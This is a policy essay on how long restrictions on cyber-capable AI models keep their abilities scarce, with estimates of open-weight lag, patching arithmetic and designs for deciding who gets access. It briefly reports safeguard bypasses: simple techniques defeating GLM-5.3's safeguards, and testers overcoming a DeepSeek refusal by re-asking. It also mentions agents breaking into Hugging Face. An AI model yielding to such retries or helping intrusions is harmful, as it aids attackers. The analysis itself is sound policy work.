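Governments that don't want to depend on American permission can download an open-weight model, and so can attackers. Restricting a model therefore keeps its abilities scarce only until people can get similar ones elsewhere. In 2026 that took roughly two to seven months, depending on the ability and how researchers measured it. Whether a delay of a few months justifies the burden on legitimate users depends largely on what defenders can do in that time.

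### How a restricted ability becomes common

A rival developer can reach the same ability on its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the two models 162 and 165 on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the ability didn't become freely available, but keeping it scarce now depended on both companies rather than on Anthropic alone.

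Open-weight developers follow some months later, partly by distilling closed models, and their models have much weaker safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but British government testers have had similar experiences with other open models, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of their hacking tasks, they simply asked again a few times.

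Costs also fall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, compared the price of long simulated attacks. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

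Finally, people can get more out of a weaker model by giving it better tools or information. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It didn't have to find the flaws, because the fixes revealed them. An attacker could use this method to exploit a flaw that Mythos found, even with a model that couldn't have found it.

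### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and count the time between them.

Epoch AI's overall estimate is that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled benchmark results. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the average lag to six months.

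*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out. The 64-day figure is more relevant to scarcity, since anyone could download a model with that score from 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

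For cyber skills, the British institute tested models on 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model attacks. It estimated that one range, which required 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a February model on the short tasks and a November 2025 model on the ranges. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks. It also warned that it couldn't predict from these figures whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

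They did repeat it within the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts each are too few to tell which is better. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest range, though two newer OpenAI models had. None of the networks had people defending them, so the results don't show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company.

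| Source | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Overall | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months after Mythos 5 |

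It is less clear when Mythos Preview's head start ended. In late September, nearly six months after the launch, Anthropic's researchers wrote that similarly capable models had "now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. But Epoch AI's index scored GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at 160 to Mythos Preview's 165. If GLM-5.3 did fall short, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably ended the head start in November, after seven months.

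### Why an overall score can mislead

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's overall measure, but its weights came out 148 days after Mythos 5, the model it matched on cyber ranges. The difference between overall and cyber performance was larger for its predecessor, Kimi K3, which seemed fairly close overall, at 95 days behind when its weights came out. British and American government testers had examined Kimi K3 in July for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

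An overall score averages many skills, so strength in mathematics or office work can hide weakness in hacking. A developer might also train an open model intensively on security work, and its overall score would show little of the resulting hacking ability.

Overall scores can also make open models look closer to closed models than they are, for two other reasons. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise more heavily for the public tests. Its index also leaves out closed models that lack enough public test results, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

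A cyber index is better for this purpose but still incomplete. Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. It is a weaker measure of how well a model finds flaws, and some models' scores come from only a few tests. The British institute's ranges cover whole attacks, but a model that stalls partway may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long tasks.

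### What a lag is worth

A simple calculation shows how much protection a lag can buy. Suppose restricted models have found a set of flaws, fixes are ready, and the share of systems still vulnerable halves at a steady rate as people install them. When attackers get an equally capable model, the remaining share is

(1/2)^(lag ÷ halving time).

With a halving time of 60 days, 12.5% of systems are still vulnerable after a 180-day lag, and about 35% after 90 days. The 60 days are illustrative, so the table varies them:

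| Time for the vulnerable share to halve | Still vulnerable after 90 days | Still vulnerable after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 60 days | 35% | 12.5% |
| 120 days | 59% | 35% |
| 365 days | 84% | 71% |

In the formula, doubling the lag has the same effect as cutting the halving time in half. In practice, patching speed varies far more than the lag. The 2026 estimates of the lag differ by a factor of three or four, while installing a fix can take days for a browser that updates itself and years for old hospital equipment. Even a developer that knew the lag exactly would therefore know little about how many systems its head start had protected.

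Extending the lag from 90 to 180 days also helps some defenders much more than others. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 60 or 120 days, the extension protects about another 23% of systems. If it halves every 30 days, the extension protects only another 11%, because most systems are already patched by day 90. If halving takes a year, the extension protects another 13%, because defenders patch so few systems in the extra time.

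The formula is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes fixes are ready on the first day. If finding and repairing the flaws takes 60 days, a 90-day lag leaves only 30 days for installation, and 71% of systems are still vulnerable at the end. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch in November. Second, attackers don't always need a model as capable as Mythos. In the Firefox test, publishing the fix let a weaker model attack everyone who hadn't received it. Restricting Mythos doesn't lengthen the defenders' head start against that kind of attack, which depends on how fast updates ship.

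### The dispute over a few months

Critics of restriction argue that it mostly burdens legitimate users, since attackers can turn to open models. This extends Stamos's objection to the June export order, which was that other public models posed the same risks as Fable. ORF Middle East, a think tank, complained that only a few hundred approved organisations could use the most cyber-capable American models, though nobody drawing up the lists could predict who would be attacked next. It concluded that restrictions had moved the frontier elsewhere without reducing attacks, and that most countries may have to build their defences on open models.

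Supporters of open release can point to Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its platform in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. In his view, a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

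Papadatos's point is also the basic argument for giving defenders a head start, which is why the British institute calls the lag "preparation time". If the vulnerable share halved every 60 days, it would have fallen to 18% in the 148 days between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

But the critics are right that defenders without access can't use those months in the same way. A hospital outside the programmes can install fixes that others produce, but otherwise it has to wait for an open model, as attackers do.

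### What happened in the autumn

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but used no novel methods. The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

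This supports the critics in one respect, because attackers evidently didn't need a restricted model to do more damage. The resold access also shows that closing off open models wouldn't have stopped them all. But the report's finding of no novel methods fits two explanations. Restriction may have kept the most dangerous abilities from criminals, or criminals may have had no use for them while so many systems remained vulnerable to ordinary attacks.

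The timing fits the idea that a lag delays attacks, since GLM-5.3 was available by mid-September. But this is weak evidence, because the centre didn't attribute the rise to any one model and attackers were also using resold access. If good practice stops nearly all these attacks, a small organisation would probably make better use of its head start by installing updates and securing its logins than by getting access to Mythos.

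American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is relevant to the other half of the argument, the burden on legitimate users. In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that both startups and large companies were adopting these models (The Record, "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", November 2026). The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

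The report attributes the trend to low prices, easy customisation and good performance. None of these suggests that companies switched because they were denied access to Mythos, so the report is poor evidence that access controls drive customers to China. But it shows that many businesses find open models good enough for ordinary work, so losing access to a closed model would harm them less than the critics imply. A security team that needs the best exploit-finding model has no such substitute until open models catch up.

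The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The ban might reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but attackers would keep their copies. Contractors that switched to the best American open model would also fall about three months further behind, according to Raschka's figures. Encouraging American companies to publish models that approach Mythos-level abilities would work against the government's effort to keep those abilities scarce, because attackers could download the models too.

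Restricting today's strongest models may also keep their capabilities scarce for only a short time. Martin quotes a National Cyber Security Centre assessment that the current closed frontier is "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027".

### Abilities with no fix to install

All of this assumes that defenders have something to install. Cryptography is a difficult case because replacing a weak algorithm across the world takes years. If the vulnerable share took two years to halve, 82% of systems would still be vulnerable after a seven-month lag. That helps explain why Anthropic went further than vetting. Martin reports that on 8 December the company said it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption.

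Defense is harder still in parts of biology, because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a newly designed virus. In the formula, the halving time is then infinite, so everyone is still vulnerable however long the lag lasts.

Delay still has some value in that case, but only while it lasts. Suppose a freely available model would add one percentage point a year to the chance of a deliberate epidemic. A five-month lag would avoid about 0.4 points of risk once, and then the full annual risk would begin. With software, a lag also lowers the risk after it ends, because the systems people repaired during the lag stay repaired.

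Governments and laboratories could get more from a delay by working on protections that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as faster vaccine production, better disease surveillance and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These take years to build, so a delay of several months is enough for only a small part of the work. Laboratory materials and practical skill can't be downloaded, so they can stay scarce after the model's knowledge has spread, and governments can still control access to them.

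Restricting a hosted model is therefore less useful in biology unless open-weight developers hold back as well. Anthropic can send Fable's riskiest biology questions to a weaker model, but that achieves little once someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as Fable. No measurement comparable to the cyber estimates shows how long such a release might take. The British institute warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and Kimi K3 shows how inaccurate an overall score could be.

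## Designs for deciding access by rule

If restricting a model keeps its abilities scarce for only two to seven months, a slow decision about access can use up much of that time. In 2026 companies and officials made most of these decisions case by case, often without publishing their reasons. A rule could set in advance who decides, on what criteria and how quickly, who hears appeals, and who answers for mistakes.

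The table compares five designs. Two of them, developers' discretion and voluntary government review, are already in use. The other three are proposals and leave some of these questions open.

| Design | Who decides | Published criteria | Time | Appeal | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | The company | Partial, such as Anthropic's lists of evidence | Targets of two days to two weeks for two Anthropic tiers; no timetable at OpenAI or Google | To the same company | The company, mainly to customers and investors |
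| Voluntary government review | Officials together with the developer | None | Up to 30 days, then a partner stage of any length | None | No single office |
| Published export threshold | Commerce Department | Technical features of a model | No wait below the threshold; a licence review above it | Mainly to the department | The department, to Congress |
| Statutory licensing or blocking power | An agency, possibly through a court | Written into law | Depends on the law | To a court | The agency, in court; the developer, through fines |
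| Independent body | A safety institute or standards body | Criteria for each tier | Open | Open | The body, if a law makes it answerable |

An invented case helps show how these designs differ. A developer has released a model that can find and exploit software flaws, with classifiers that block such work for the public. Researchers at another company report a prompt that gets past the classifiers, and the developer replies that other public models can already do everything the prompt exposes. A network of 30 rural hospitals wants a version with fewer safeguards to test its own systems. The cybersecurity agency of an allied country asks for the same version.

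### The developer decides

If the developer has full discretion, it judges the disputed weakness itself. It knows the model best and can act within hours, but it loses sales if it agrees that the model is unsafe. The hospitals can apply to the developer's verification programme, but if it rejects them, they can appeal only to the developer. The ally can get access only if the developer wants to serve foreign governments and the US government doesn't object.

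Kembery and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might lack the incentive to manage access responsibly, especially where doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders. They recommended that companies publish, within a year, their criteria for widening access, rolling it back and withholding a model altogether.

By late 2026 the companies had done more to set rules for granting access than for withdrawing it. A penetration testing firm can look up which documents Anthropic asks applicants for, but a hospital that builds its security work around a model has much less information about what would lead the company to withdraw it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks could help if the company attached a response to each level, such as suspending a model at level 4. Kembery and colleagues also suggested that governments consider how to help people harmed by losing access,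 who in June included every Fable customer.

Project Glasswing gave critics of company discretion their best example. In April, Anthropic alone decided which organisations could prepare for a capability it considered too dangerous to sell. Those it left out had almost no published criteria to meet and nobody outside the company to appeal to. Critics object that a private company became the arbiter of a strategic technology without anyone giving it that role.

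Better criteria would not fully answer this, because a company would still have to make political judgements that knowing a lot about AI doesn't qualify it to make. If Anthropic promised to help democracies first, it would have to take a position on disputed elections and on allies whose democracy is weakening. If it chose "credible defenders" instead, its staff might think of the firms that run American infrastructure, while someone in a smaller country might think of their own government's security agency.

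Anthropic had to make some decision, though, and releasing the model to everyone or keeping it in-house would also have affected people who had no say. It seems reasonable to accept one such emergency decision from a company and to expect published rules and an outside appeal by the next one. Anthropic has since published evidence requirements, but appeals still go to the company itself.

### Officials decide

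Moving the decision to a government solves the legitimacy problem only for people who can vote that government out. It does not help the allied agency in the example, because the US government is no more answerable to the citizens of that agency's country than Anthropic is.

Voluntary review also handles the disputed weakness badly, because the researchers report it after the 30 days are over. Trump's June order gives officials no power to recall a model, so they would have to persuade the developer or find another law to use. The hospitals have no way to apply for early access and would get it only if the developer or an official thought of them.

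Officials may also favour political friends or companies they already know. Stan reported that the White House had previewed its framework with selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition calling for publication, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs and leaves everyone else uninformed.

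Favouritism of this kind can arise without corruption. An official who needs comments on a draft quickly will call the companies whose lawyers they already talk to every week. Political favouritism of the kind Conner described would be more serious, though he offered no evidence of it. A company that picks its own customers can also favour some applicants over others, but an applicant refused by one company can try another, whereas a government can shut it out of all of them.

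### Commerce publishes an export threshold

A published threshold in the temporary 0Y521 category, as Mayer Brown suggested, would be clearly better than a letter to one company, because every developer would know in advance what concerned the government.

Choosing what to measure is difficult. If the threshold applies to the underlying model, the public version in the example needs an export licence even if its classifiers work perfectly. If it instead applies to the model with its safeguards on, the result depends on the disputed weakness, and Commerce must again weigh contested evidence about one prompt. Officials might prefer to test the underlying model, which is simpler, and exempt versions whose safeguards pass a specified test, though someone would still have to run that test.

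An American hospital network wouldn't need a licence for most of its staff, but might need one before a foreign doctor or security analyst used the model. If the rule listed exempt countries, an ally would at least know whether it needed a licence.

Publishing a threshold also doesn't settle whether remote use of a model is legally an export. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passed it, could help settle that, but it wouldn't set the threshold or require Commerce to explain a refusal to the ally.

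### A power to block, written into law

When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, the company had described such a process in its Advanced AI Framework (2026), which proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

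These developers would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, publish the results, and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic was asking lawmakers to cover cyberattacks, which its own policy's thresholds leave out. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
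- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. Developers could still release a model without waiting for permission, so this is not licensing in the strict sense. Under strict licensing, each month of review would shorten any head start for defenders by a month.

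Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for each remedy, forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk, and make it hold equally capable models to the same standards. Developers could challenge a remedy through fast judicial review. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might act before going to court, but its measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

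The disputed weakness shows a gap in this plan. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition covers only stolen or maliciously altered weights, actual harm, loss of control that injures someone, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would not count. If lawmakers also adopted the strictest limit on the agency, officials could not act until the developer or its evaluator found a significant risk, even if they believed the researchers.

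That would prevent a repeat of the June order, which Commerce based on evidence that outside experts disputed. But it would also make the decision depend on the evaluator, who might not be testing at the time. Anthropic proposes a risk report at least every six months, yet it released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. Adding serious jailbreaks to the 15-day rule and requiring a quick independent test of each would solve much of this problem.

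The plan does less for the hospitals and the ally, because it mainly governs whether a model may be on the market rather than who may use its less restricted version. The equal-treatment rule protects developers, so an applicant left off a partner list couldn't rely on it. Anthropic does want governments to pay for engineers and security services at regional hospitals, and to help design vetting that could admit many defenders.

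Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. But Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, called the obligations on developers "not ambitious". The size thresholds weaken the accusation of lock-in because they exempt small competitors, but they would also exempt a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may eventually have to replace the computation threshold.

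Existing state measures mostly require disclosure. Anthropic has backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but thinks transparency alone is not enough. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's civilian-led body would give critics an identifiable office to hold responsible. The hospitals would benefit only if the law let applicants, not just developers, challenge a decision.

### An independent body sets the tiers

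In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation start from the user and divide AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone can use it anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with checks that tighten as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 covers frontier systems, where only vetted organisations get access and nobody can download the weights.

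A regulator would rate each system on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

For example, a tutoring program for schools might score 1 for both purpose and capability. If it could act unsupervised for days on a pupil's behalf, its autonomy would move it towards Tier 3. A developer therefore can't get a lower tier just by describing a powerful system as educational.

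This rule is simple, but read strictly, it would end public access to the model in the example and to every other frontier chatbot. The model's underlying capability puts it in Tier 3, and good classifiers can't lower its tier, because demonstrated safety only affects the conditions of access within a tier. A regulator could avoid this outcome by rating the public version as a separate system whose classifiers reduce what it can do. The tier would then depend on whether the classifiers work, which the researchers and the developer dispute.

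Under Toh and Jain's rule for such disputes, a system that hasn't demonstrated its safety gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies the evidence. Under Anthropic's plan, by contrast, the model stays available until someone establishes a violation. The right default depends on which mistake does more harm. Narrow access makes sense if the bypass might let strangers attack power stations, but it would be excessive for a prompt that finds flaws any scanner can find. A short deadline for the evidence would limit the damage in both cases.

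The hospitals would qualify for Tier 3 on need, but might fail on their own security, since the regulator also considers an applicant's safeguards. Toh and Jain's design offers the ally more than the other designs do. They want national AI safety institutes to certify tiers in their own countries, and an international body to publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes technical standards for the internet. The ally could then point to criteria that the US government had also accepted.

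However, companies follow internet standards largely because their products wouldn't work together otherwise, whereas a developer that ignores an access tier gains customers. National laws would therefore have to back the tiers. Toh and Jain concede that some developers in some countries will publish the weights of powerful models regardless, and that their proposal would concentrate capability in fewer hands.

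### Limiting the capability itself

All these designs determine who can use an existing model. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit, Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

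The proposal followed months of similar appeals. In June OpenAI had called for "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", although The Decoder thought this fit awkwardly with the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He then suggested perplexity as a common measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

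Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers run the model on a passage of N tokens and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity and loss both fall as models improve, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, which a lab could go below only after showing its safeguards.

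Perplexity has some advantages over computing power as a measure. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that AI research is speeding up largely because labs use computing power more efficiently. A cap on computation would miss those gains, while perplexity reflects any that improve prediction.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss captures only pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Labs could easily game it. A loss limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

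Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, two years under a cap would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed models. If a cap left later training as the only way to improve, labs would probably invest more in that training, and the cap would slow them less.

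Perplexity would do little to settle the invented case, because the researchers dispute the classifiers, which don't affect the base model's score. OpenAI's rule would depend on whether the developer had shown enough safeguards, but Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check, where the first limit would be or any penalty for ignoring it. A limit also applies to the whole model, so it can't give the hospitals access while keeping the hacking skills from the public. Even with a well-chosen limit, one of the other designs would be needed to decide who may use the models below it.

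### When competitors agree to hold back

Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind. An agreement among labs to follow such rules could break US antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less.

Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. Labs that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument. They might do better with a narrow technical standard that was public, open to every developer and clearly tied to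 a safety test.

Asking the government for a rule is much safer, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter with Kaplan and Pachocki asking the government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

Labs can also adopt the common limits individually, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. This lowers the antitrust risk, though competitors who make matching promises after talking to each other may still appear to have an agreement. It also weakens the limits, since a lab can drop its promise when a competitor moves ahead. A binding agreement would protect cautious labs better but expose them to more legal risk. A law imposing the same limit on every company would avoid this conflict, because no company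 would need its competitors' consent.

In its framework, Anthropic asks for legal protection so that developers can share jailbreak data, vetting practices and threat intelligence. That would help with the disputed weakness, since competitors could quickly test the same prompt on their own models. It isn't clear that the protection would also cover an agreement about release dates. But if developers exchanged the names of applicants they had refused, one company's mistake could shut the hospital network out of every programme. Any such protection should therefore let developers share methods and evidence of attacks, but require each to make its own decision about an applicant.
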